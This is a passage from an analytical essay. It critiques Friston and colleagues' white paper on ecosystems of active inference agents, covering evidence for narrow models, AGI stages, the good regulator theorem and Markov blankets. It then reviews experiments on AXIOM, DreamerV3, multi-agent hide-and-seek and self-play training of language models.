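The white paper also appeals to sparse coupling, meaning that most things do not directly affect most other things. For example, air temperature directly affects a person's skin but not their liver. Parts with different connections receive different information, and Friston and colleagues say that this, together with the structure of the network, often leads to functional specialisation. They cite earlier work for this claim rather than deriving it. A claim about what often happens is also too weak to support the rest of the argument, because a designer can connect parts densely.

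A collective's internal states are its members, so to model a varied world, its members have to vary enough to match it. Friston and colleagues therefore expect the members to differ. But members also have to predict one another, which requires many shared beliefs, and this limits how different they can become.

They illustrate belief sharing by adding five friends to the dark room. With the numbers used above, each trunk-like touch multiplies the odds of an elephant by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Starting from even odds, one person who makes six such touches in a row reaches odds of 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1. Six people who each make one such touch and report it reach the same odds in a sixth of the time. The reports help only if everyone has the same idea of a trunk and a word for it. They must also be independent. If five people repeat what the sixth told them, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, but a group that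 counts each report as a new touch will reach 4,096 to 1. In the white paper's plan, messages between agents carry their place of origin, which would help to catch this mistake.

The six people in this example have the same abilities and differ only in where they stand, so any two of them could swap places without affecting the result. The example therefore supports role specialisation, but gives little support for specialised skill or specialised learning. Six copies of one general learner, placed around the room, would do equally well. Friston and colleagues want more diversity than this. They reject the ant colony as a model because most ants are replaceable copies of one another, and they argue that every person knows something nobody else does. But people know different things because they have lived different lives, and copies of a general learner would also diverge if they had different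 experiences.

### The cost of unused breadth

The argument depends heavily on the claim that evidence favours a model no broader than its niche. A small example shows how strong that preference is. Suppose an agent observes one symbol at a time from a set of eight, but only two ever occur in its niche. A wide model allows for all eight symbols, while a narrow model allows for only those two.

If both models are fixed and spread their probability evenly, the wide model gives each observation a probability of 1/8 and the narrow model gives it 1/2. After $n$ observations, the narrow model's evidence is therefore $4^n$ times the wide model's, which is 1,048,576 times after 10 observations.

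Now let both models learn how often each symbol occurs, starting from a uniform prior, meaning that every possible set of frequencies is equally likely at first. The probability of seeing a particular symbol next is then the number of times it has already appeared, plus 1, divided by the total number of observations plus the number of symbols the model allows for. After $k$ observations the narrow learner divides by $k+2$ and the wide learner by $k+8$, so the next observation favours the narrow learner by a factor of $(k+8)/(k+2)$. That is 4 for the first observation, 1.5 for the eleventh and about 1.06 for the hundred-and-first. Multiplying these factors together gives the narrow learner's total advantage:

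$$\frac{(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)(n+5)(n+6)(n+7)}{5040}.$$

| Observations | Advantage of the narrow learner | Cost of breadth per observation, learners | Cost per observation, fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 1,768 | 1.08 bits | 2 bits |
| 100 | about 260 million | 0.28 bits | 2 bits |
| 1,000 | about 200 trillion | 0.05 bits | 2 bits |

The narrow learner's total advantage keeps growing, but its advantage per observation shrinks towards zero. After 100 observations the wide learner assigns less than 6 per cent of its probability to the six symbols it has never seen, so its predictions are nearly as good as the narrow learner's. The evidence criterion penalises unused breadth, but only mildly in a system that learns.

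Even this overstates the disadvantage of breadth, because the narrow learner was told which two symbols to expect, which in Chollet's terms gave it better priors. Suppose an agent instead gives half its initial credence to the wide learner's model and divides the other half equally among the 28 possible pairs of symbols. Its evidence is a weighted average over all these models, so it is always at least 1/56 of the evidence for the correct narrow learner. However long the agent runs, its total log evidence is therefore less than six bits below the narrow learner's. Friston and colleagues have little reason to object to such an agent, since they treat selection among models as a slow form of learning.

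The result also reverses if the niche widens. Both narrow models give a third symbol zero probability, so if one appears, the evidence for them drops to zero permanently, while the evidence for the wide models stays above zero. The criterion that favoured a narrow model therefore favours a broad one if an agent meets many kinds of problem, or might do so later.

The example leaves out how much computation agents need, which may be a better reason for keeping them small. Friston and colleagues cite Landauer's principle, according to which irreversibly erasing or overwriting information uses a minimum amount of energy. That minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature, far below what real computers use, so it doesn't help in choosing between designs. But exact inference in a large probabilistic model takes an enormous amount of calculation, which the white paper accepts as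 the main drawback of its approach. VERSES's *R&D Overview* acknowledges that most machine-learning researchers doubt purely Bayesian methods can scale, and offers a modular design with faster learning as the solution. Small agents may therefore suit active inference for reasons that don't apply to other methods.

### AGI and the stages of development

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues object to picturing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single, monolithic system. They do not reject AGI itself, although people sometimes cite the paper as a case against it. Their plan for the technology has five stages, four of which use active inference, and the second of those four "corresponds to" AGI in the popular account of AI progress.

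| Stage | What it involves | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: Systemic | Current AI, such as deep learning, which maps inputs to outputs | – | none |
| S1: Sentient | Agents that act on beliefs, seeking both information and preferred outcomes | established | 6 months |
| S2: Sophisticated | Agents that plan by asking what they will believe after acting | established | 1 year |
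| S3: Sympathetic | Agents that can take the perspective of users and other agents | provisional | 2 years |
| S4: Shared | A collective of such agents and people, roughly "artificial super-intelligence" | aspirational | 8 years |

("Sentient" here means responsive to sensory impressions, with no claim about consciousness.)

S2 describes a single agent and comes before the stages about understanding or joining with others. Yet the white paper concludes that both AGI and superintelligence will emerge from networked intelligences. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the S2 label is only a loose reference to popular usage. The definition of S2 also covers how an agent plans but not how many kinds of task it can do or learn. An agent that plays only one board game could meet the definition by choosing moves for what they reveal about its opponent.

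The company's own publications are even more favourable to AGI. VERSES's *Executive Summary of "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles"* describes small agents that may be specialised, and says that AI able to learn, plan and question itself as people do would be "the world's first true AGI". Elsewhere on its website, VERSES says its guiding hypothesis is that AGI can be achieved through ecosystems of agents. VERSES's *Research Roadmap* calls S4 the "north star".

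The deadlines for S1 to S3 have passed, counting from either the first release or the revision. Friston and colleagues did not specify whether a stage had to work in a laboratory or at scale by its deadline. They already considered the proof of principle established for S1 and S2, so the deadlines probably referred to deployment. In late 2025 VERSES was presenting robots that work without pre-training, agents that infer emotions, and a game-playing agent called AXIOM. This research is relevant to S1 to S3. On an undated page, VERSES says its work contributes to the development of S2 and S3, but it does not claim to have reached either.

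Commercial use was modest. In April 2026 VERSES (2026) announced an extended consulting arrangement with an investment firm, for which it had built an active inference model of financial markets. VERSES (2026) had reported in February that its founders, René and Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons. On 18 June VERSES (2026) announced that it would end all AI research and development and that Friston had resigned as chief science officer. It cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product development and the time it would take to earn revenue. In July VERSES (2026) disclosed that the interim chief executive and the chief financial officer had also resigned before the end of June.

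A company can run out of money even if its theory is sound, and other researchers can continue the work. But the deployment forecasts for S2 and S3 appear to have failed, since none of these announcements describes either stage in use at scale. The forecast deadline for S4 is the end of 2030 or the start of 2032.

### A theory that covers rocks

Friston and colleagues intend their account to cover everything "from rocks to rockstars". In a footnote, they write that the interior of a rock "knows" its surroundings are well below the melting point of rock. If lasting counts as gathering evidence for a model of one's world, then anything that lasts fits its niche. The claim that human intelligence fits a niche would then be true by definition, and would not show how broad the niche is or how widely people can learn.

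The white paper makes this difficulty worse by citing a result that all canonical neural networks minimise their free energy. If so, a single enormous network and a swarm of small agents would both minimise free energy, so this cannot be the reason to prefer the swarm.

Defenders can reply that the theory allows for differences of degree between systems. Friston and colleagues say that rocks are not agents as such, and that more elaborate systems can represent more about the things they interact with. A general principle that can't be tested can also be useful if it helps researchers build specific models that can be. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) takes a similar view of the free energy principle, the general claim behind active inference that persisting systems behave as if they minimise free energy. Experiments may be unable to refute it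 as a mathematical principle, but researchers can still ask which real systems meet its assumptions, some of which are restrictive.

The mathematics has also had problems. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) gave a counterexample to a central lemma in the original formulation and showed that other steps needed unstated assumptions. They said these faults do not conclusively rule out the general ideas. The reply about degrees keeps active inference viable as a way of designing agents, but it also means that the case for specialised agents has to come from comparing particular agents on particular tasks.

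### The good regulator theorem

Friston and colleagues cite the good regulator theorem to support the claim that successful systems must model their surroundings. They take it to mean that physical systems must contain structures that mirror whatever they can control. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives an equally strong version, that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, but the original theorem is weaker than both.

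Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises their entropy. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by shifting probability towards the more common one, so it isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator keeps only one response for each state. Its behaviour is then a mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

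For example, a heating controller might choose "high" in cold weather, "low" in mild weather and "off" in hot weather. That rule is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, although it cannot predict tomorrow's weather. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) uses the language of reinforcement learning to explain that the so-called model is really a policy, which picks an action for each state without predicting the next state. If one setting were best in all weathers, a heater stuck on that setting would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that their title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* is more favourable, and calls the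 actual result "pretty neat".

Stronger results exist. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points to the internal model principle in control theory. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a working copy of the process that generates them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more widely applicable result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. These beliefs may be trivial, though, and different observers might attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

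These results give some support to the idea that a controller's structure reflects what it controls, but they do not establish how much one controller should control. A system that regulates a hundred different environments needs whatever structure those environments require, and it could keep that structure in one general learner or divide it among a hundred specialists.

### Where one agent ends

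The white paper uses Markov blankets to separate agents from their surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between the inside of a system and the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The usual example is a cell membrane.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature confuses two uses of Markov blankets. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are a statistical tool for identifying which variables in a model a researcher can ignore. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between an organism and its world. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model does not prove a boundary exists in nature. Bruineberg and colleagues also distinguish inference with a model, which a scientist does when studying a system, from inference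 within a model, which the system supposedly does.

Ramstead (2021), one of the white paper's 20 contributors, criticised both distinctions in *The empire strikes back*. He approached the distinction between kinds of inference through instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for prediction and need not describe reality as it is. Instrumentalism is a respectable position, but it weakens an argument meant to derive the right design for AI from the structure of nature.

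Other critics doubt that blankets are common or easy to find. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* gives the example of X-rays, which can reach neurons without passing through the senses. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds that, as systems gain dimensions, essentially all of them have blankets "in the appropriate sense", provided the definition allows soft blankets that leak a little. This may cover difficult cases such as candle flames, whose matter is always changing. But if nearly everything has a blanket, we learn little about a thing from the fact that it has one, and the worry about rocks returns. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) offers a more promising approach, a method for finding boundaries that move and change. It attributes many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on static blankets.

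Several of the critics it answers had pointed out that one system can have many blankets, and that choosing among them involves modelling decisions. The number of agents therefore depends on where the boundaries are drawn, which matters for the choice between one general learner and an ecosystem. An analyst could draw one blanket around a data centre and count its machines as a single broad intelligence, or draw a thousand around the programs running inside it and count the same machines as a crowd of narrow ones.

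## AXIOM: an active inference agent tested against general learning algorithms

Theory leaves open how much an agent should assume about its niche, so VERSES ran an experiment. *AXIOM* (Heins et al., 2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from on-screen images. Earlier active inference agents mostly handled small tasks, using a model that researchers designed by hand for each one. AXIOM uses the same settings for ten games. It starts with a few assumptions about how objects behave, which are meant to replace much of the data that neural networks need.

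### From pixels to predictions

AXIOM's model has four parts, the first of which finds objects. A game screen has 33,600 pixels (210 × 160), and the model treats each one as a point with a colour and a position. It explains these points with up to 32 "slots", each a soft-edged blob with its own position, colour, width and height, and calculates which slot most probably produced each pixel.

The second part sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so what the agent learns about one falling rock applies to every rock that looks like it.

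The third part is a library of motions, which all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule,

$$x_t = D_l\,x_{t-1} + b_l,$$

where $x$ lists an object's properties, such as position and velocity, and $D_l$ and $b_l$ are the fixed numbers that define rule $l$. For example, a ball in free flight might follow the rule "add the velocity to the position and keep the velocity". If it is at 50 and moves 3 pixels per frame, it goes to 53, then 56. A bounce needs a second rule, which changes the velocity from 3 to −3.

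The fourth part predicts which motion rule comes next. Each of its components links a situation to a motion rule and a reward. The situation includes the object's type, position and velocity, the nearest object and the distance to it, and the player's action. In a Pong-like game, one component might link "ball touching paddle" to the bounce rule, and another "ball past paddle" to the loss of a point.

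### Adding, merging and planning

The agent adds components as it plays. If no existing component explains a new observation well enough to meet a set threshold, the agent creates another one to fit it, and a single event can be enough to trigger this.

This soon produces too many components, each tied to one event. Suppose the player has missed the ball at the far left of the screen and again at the far right. The agent then has two components that predict a lost point, and neither covers the middle. Every 500 frames, the agent tries merging similar pairs of components in the fourth part of the model, and keeps each merge that doesn't lower a lower bound on the model evidence. One broad component can then predict a lost point anywhere along the bottom edge, including places where the player has never missed.

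To choose an action, the agent imagines 512 sequences of 32 actions and runs each through its model three times, which makes 49,152 imagined steps for every real one. It gives each sequence the score

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{31} 0.99^{\tau}\left(\hat r_\tau + 0.1\,\widehat{IG}_\tau\right),$$

averaged over the three runs. Here $\hat r_\tau$ is the predicted reward $\tau$ steps ahead, and $\widehat{IG}_\tau$ is the information the agent expects to gain about its own model. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. (The paper's general equation gives information gain the opposite sign, which would penalise curiosity, but its planning algorithm adds it as here.)

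### What the designers assumed

| Built in | Learned during play |
|---|---|
| The screen consists of objects, each a patch of roughly one colour | How many objects there are |
| Colour and shape show what type an object is | Which types the game contains |
| Objects move by linear rules and switch between them | Which rules, and how many |
| An object interacts with its nearest neighbour within a short distance | What each interaction does, and what wins or loses points |

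These assumptions reduce the data an agent needs because they rule out most of what could happen. If a ball crosses a screen at constant speed, an agent that assumes straight-line motion can work out the speed from two frames and predict the rest of the path. An agent that treats every position as unrelated to the others has to see the ball at each position before it can predict the next. Neural networks fall somewhere between these extremes. If the ball swerves continuously, the first agent needs a new straight segment for each piece of the curve, and its advantage shrinks.

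*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM's assumptions as matching the kind of motion found in arcade games. They would be a poor fit for a page of text or a crowded street. Heins and colleagues call it a limitation that people engineered these assumptions, and they hope later agents will infer them from data.

In Chollet's terms, AXIOM needs less experience because it has more priors, so learning from fewer frames does not by itself make it the more intelligent learner. Judging that would also require measuring how much of the solution its designers supplied.

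### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues designed both AXIOM and the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games generated with help from a large language model. Several imitate Atari classics: Bounce resembles Pong, Impact resembles Breakout, and Cross resembles Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. All ten have single-coloured shapes, two to five possible actions, and rewards of +1 or −1. To isolate fast learning, Heins and colleagues left out the visual complexity and long delays before reward that make established benchmarks hard. That purpose is reasonable, but the resulting games closely fit AXIOM's assumptions.

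Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. One rival, BBF, learns the value of actions without predicting what the screen will show. The other, DreamerV3, is a general algorithm from *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). Both ran mostly with their published settings, which included shrinking the images to 84 × 84 pixels for BBF and 96 × 96 for DreamerV3, while AXIOM received full-size images.

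The table gives the total reward over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns show AXIOM without merging and AXIOM without the information term in its planning.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
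| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM scored higher than both rivals in six games, about the same as the better rival in two, and lower than both on Cross and Drive, according to the figures Heins and colleagues report. They nevertheless write that it did at least about as well as both in every game. AXIOM's lead over DreamerV3 on Impact is small relative to the variation between DreamerV3's runs, which had a standard deviation of 83. But its leads on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are far too large to be due to chance.

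More practice narrowed some of the gaps. After 100,000 steps, BBF played Hunt about as well as AXIOM had after 10,000, but DreamerV3 still played it at close to random level. On Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM's score, so AXIOM's assumptions seem to have helped it play that game better as well as learn it faster.

| | Parameters | Time to update the model, per step | Time to plan, per step |
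|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3–1.6 million | 18 ms | 252–534 ms |
| BBF | 6.47 million | 135 ms | none |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 ms | 823 ms |

AXIOM's model is much smaller than BBF's or DreamerV3's, and its size depends on the game. Learning takes little compute, but planning takes a lot. When AXIOM plans with the 512 sequences that Heins and colleagues used for their main results, a step takes about 552 milliseconds, four times as long as BBF's. At that rate 10,000 steps would take about 92 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of about 30 minutes for both AXIOM and BBF. DreamerV3 took two and a half hours. AXIOM could probably plan with less compute, because using only 64 sequences made no significant difference to its scores.

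### Removing parts and changing appearances

Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Merging lets an agent that has met a dog in one corner of the field learn that dogs are dangerous everywhere.

Removing the information term raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This is awkward for active inference, because the search for information is the part of the agent that most clearly comes from the theory. Early on, collisions are informative, so an agent with this term seeks them out and loses points. Heins and colleagues expect the term to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find.

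These totals can be a poor measure of how well an agent plays. On Cross, the version without the information term got the best score, −7. It stopped attempting to cross the road after its first few collisions, so it lost few points.

Another variant had a fixed distance at which objects count as interacting, so it did not have to learn this. It scored higher than standard AXIOM in nine games and beat both rivals in all ten. Heins and colleagues warn that the distance needs tuning for each game, though their appendix lists the same value for all ten. So giving AXIOM one more correct assumption usually improved its score.

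The researchers also changed the games' appearance after 5,000 steps. When squares became circles and triangles, AXIOM performed almost as before. When the colours changed, its scores often dropped and then recovered, because it treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. DreamerV3's scores also dropped in some games after the colour change. BBF was unaffected, perhaps because it had learned so little by then.

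The researchers could repair AXIOM by making it ignore colour and identify objects by shape. This worked in Explode, where the shapes differ, but not in Hunt or Fruits, where some things to collect have the same shape as things to avoid. People can read and correct the model, which is a real advantage. But this correction came from someone who knew what had changed, so it is little evidence of how widely the agent can learn by itself. The paper calls these changes "perturbations of game mechanics", yet the rules stayed the same. A change of rules, like the one in Legg and Hutter's chess example, would have tested learning more directly.

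### One algorithm for 150 tasks

Like AXIOM, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the future, but people built less into DreamerV3's model. Its neural networks learn their own compact description of each observation and are not designed to pick out objects. DreamerV3 then improves its behaviour by practising on sequences that the model predicts.

According to Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 outperforms specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes using the same settings for camera images and body-sensor readings, continuous and discrete actions, and two- and three-dimensional worlds. AXIOM's assumptions would help little in many of these cases.

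Fixed settings can work this widely partly because the algorithm rescales what it receives. It passes sensor readings, for example, through the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1),$$

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. A thousandfold difference between two tasks becomes a tenfold one, and the same learning rate has a better chance of suiting both. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) reports similar robustness in drone navigation, where researchers reused one DreamerV3-style configuration across environments without retuning it.

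However, even with a single configuration, DreamerV3 trains a new model for each task. AXIOM does too, so a copy of either that has learned Bounce cannot play Gold. The comparison is therefore about how much a designer should assume before learning starts, and it gives no evidence on whether one trained system could do everything. It also doesn't test an ecosystem of specialists, since each agent plays alone. Heins and colleagues say that Bayesian agents can keep adapting without forgetting what they have learned. Running one copy of AXIOM through all ten games in turn would have tested this, but they didn't report such a run.

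The evidence for broad learning is much stronger for DreamerV3 than for AXIOM, which has been shown to learn quickly in a narrow family of games. We would expect both results if assumptions help inside the niche they describe and hurt performance outside it. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes a design in between. It adds information about objects to a flexible, learned neural model, because models trained to reproduce every pixel often miss small objects that matter to the task. The design assumes only that objects are worth tracking.

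### Replications and harder games

VERSES promoted the result as a victory over Google DeepMind. It reported normalised scores of 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3, and said that AXIOM reached competence in 3,175 steps and DreamerV3 in 24,207. DreamerV3's step count is more than twice the benchmark's limit, so it must come from longer runs or an extrapolation.

VERSES also said that an independent laboratory had validated the results. The validation report, which Soothsayer Analytics wrote and VERSES hosts on its website, covers the same ten games. Such a check can catch errors in the code or scoring, but it cannot show whether AXIOM works on games that its developers did not design.

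The code is public, but no research group independent of VERSES appears to have published a replication. There also seems to be no later version of AXIOM and no published test on a harder benchmark. VERSES had earlier aimed for human-level play on real Atari games after 12 minutes, but the AXIOM paper leaves Atari and Minecraft to future work.

Other groups have meanwhile tackled harder games using learned models with fewer built-in assumptions. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on Craftax-classic, a survival game that requires exploration and long-term reasoning. After a million steps it earned 69.66 per cent of the maximum reward, against 53.2 per cent for DreamerV3 and 65.0 per cent for people. DreamerV3 was therefore no longer the most data-efficient general method to compare AXIOM with. In *Training Agents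 Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. AXIOM might do well on such games with richer assumptions about objects, but outsiders will probably have to test this because VERSES ended its AI research in June 2026.

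## Hide-and-seek: whether interaction between agents produces general ability

### The limits of learning alone

AXIOM and DreamerV3 learn alone, in games that somebody had to design. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto for multi-agent research, argues that learning this way limits how intelligent such agents can become. It gives the example of a one-player version of Go, where the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this into real Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

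Researchers can keep a lone agent learning by giving it new environments, but building them takes about as much work as designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They propose letting many agents learn in the same environment. When one agent finds a better strategy, the others' old strategies work less well, so they have to learn something new, which then changes the situation for the first agent. This automatic curriculum, or "autocurriculum", has precedents in nature. For example, early photosynthesising organisms filled the air with oxygen, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

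Agents in an autocurriculum don't need the built-in drive to seek information that active inference agents have. An agent that only tries to increase its reward will still explore, because the best way to earn reward keeps changing. Cooperation can create new problems too. Farmers who share a pasture may agree on a rule against overgrazing, but then somebody has to enforce it, and each farmer would rather leave that to the others.

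Following Legg and Hutter, Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. Oudeyer uses niches to argue that intelligence is not general, but Leibo and colleagues argue that general intelligence develops through a long series of niches. This requires agents to keep something from each niche that helps in the next. Otherwise they could end up fitted only to the latest niche.

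Leibo and colleagues recognise a related danger: self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can repeat the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who always respond to their opponent's latest strategy go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Developers often include older copies among the opponents to prevent this. On whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not". They suggest that humans escaped such cycles through an exceptionally long cultural memory, which let one innovation build on another.

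### Six strategies

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers move among randomly generated walls and rooms containing three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, so the hiders have time to prepare. On each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for using boxes or ramps.

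| Strategy | Games played before it appeared (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | few |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it in place | 25 million |
| Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
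| Hiders lock every box before building | more than 380 million |

Agents could ride boxes because of a quirk in the simulation that let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps.

Each strategy was a response to the one before, as the manifesto predicts. But the sequence also depended on the environment's design. With random walls, all six strategies appeared even when one hider faced one seeker with a fixed number of boxes. Without walls, only four appeared, or two if the game was also one-against-one. Baker and colleagues doubt that their environment would produce a seventh. Through interaction, the agents learned much more from one environment than its designers had foreseen, but this did not solve the problem problem.

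In the runs the researchers timed, agents needed 132 million games and 34 hours of large-scale computing to learn to lock the ramps away.

A single neural network controlled all the hiders and seekers. The hiders still divided up the work, often fetching a box each, so they took on different roles without differing in ability. When each agent had its own network, all six strategies still appeared, but the agents needed more experience to learn them.

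### Five tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues next asked whether training in hide-and-seek helped agents learn other tasks. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with a network that started from random values and with one trained to explore through rewards for reaching situations it had rarely encountered. For four of the tasks, they reset each network's final layer before training the network on the task. For the counting task, they left the network unchanged and trained only a small addition that read the answer from its memory.

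| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then say how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
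| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the random start, but slightly slower to learn |

The shelter result is surprising because hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet this training gave the network no advantage over an untrained one. Baker and colleagues suspect that its skills were entangled in a way that made them hard to reuse. They attribute the gains on the other tasks to useful ways of representing what an agent observes, called features, which carried over more easily.

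The researchers also tested networks saved at each stage of the game. Scores on lock and return, which tests memory for places, rose at every stage, and the last network did 20 per cent better than the first. On object counting, the network from the first stage did much better than either baseline, but later networks lost this ability. On the two construction tasks, the network from before any tool use did about as well as later ones, so learning to use tools made no clear difference to building.

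All five tests used only the kinds of objects, senses and actions found in the game, and most of the results came from three training runs. A different method of retraining might have recovered more of what the agents knew. On the other hand, the comparison of learning speed leaves out the hundreds of millions of games the agents had already played, which would count as experience under Chollet's measure. The evidence suggests that the skill of building shelters was tied to its niche. There is less reason to think the ability to learn was, because the trained network could still learn new tasks about as well as a fresh one.

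### Self-play in language models

More recent experiments have produced larger gains, but they start with models already trained on huge amounts of text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although the training included no problems like those in the tests. Training against fixed opponents failed, which supports the manifesto's claim that a learner benefits from opponents that keep improving. Liu and colleagues also found examples of the model applying methods from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

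Poker alone raised the average to 43.4 per cent, so the other two games added only about one point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained just two points from self-play. Much of Qwen's improvement may therefore have come from learning to use abilities it had already acquired from text.

In *GameSmith*, a later experiment with a useful control, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 more games. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions gave different outcomes. Qwen3-4B-Base learned first by imitating a larger model and then by self-play.

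| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score on 13 reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 45.5% |
| Imitating the larger model on the three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the larger model on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitating the larger model on the full collection of games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Imitation on the full collection produced 17 points of improvement. Problems that were not games produced 15.3 points, 90 per cent as much. Self-play then added 2.4 points. Games and self-play both seem to help, but most of the improvement in this experiment came from imitating a stronger reasoner.

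Li and colleagues found that transfer increased with the number of game families, and they say that a shortage of games limited earlier work, which is another instance of the problem problem. They had a language model design more games, which the players' interaction alone would not have supplied.

*Stratagem* (2026) identifies another obstacle. A model rewarded only for winning may learn rules such as "King beats Queen", which help in poker and nowhere else. The paper proposes giving extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning would also apply elsewhere. If this weighting is necessary, competition alone does not reliably favour general skills over narrow ones.

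### Species that specialise

Interaction can also push agents apart. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) let the size of a population depend on its success. A "species" is a set of agents that share one neural network, and its members live on "islands", which are separate copies of the same environment. The fraction of a species that lives on island $i$ is on average

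$$\mu(i) = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}},$$

and after each episode the weights change according to

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_i \nabla_w\, \mu(i)\,\bigl(\phi_i - \eta \log \mu(i)\bigr).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the average reward that the species earned on island $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the population shifts between islands. The term with $\eta$ keeps some members on less successful islands. Suppose 240 members are split evenly between two islands, where they earn average rewards of 10 and 6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first island's share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, or 132 members. The total stays the same, so the process is more like migration than population growth.

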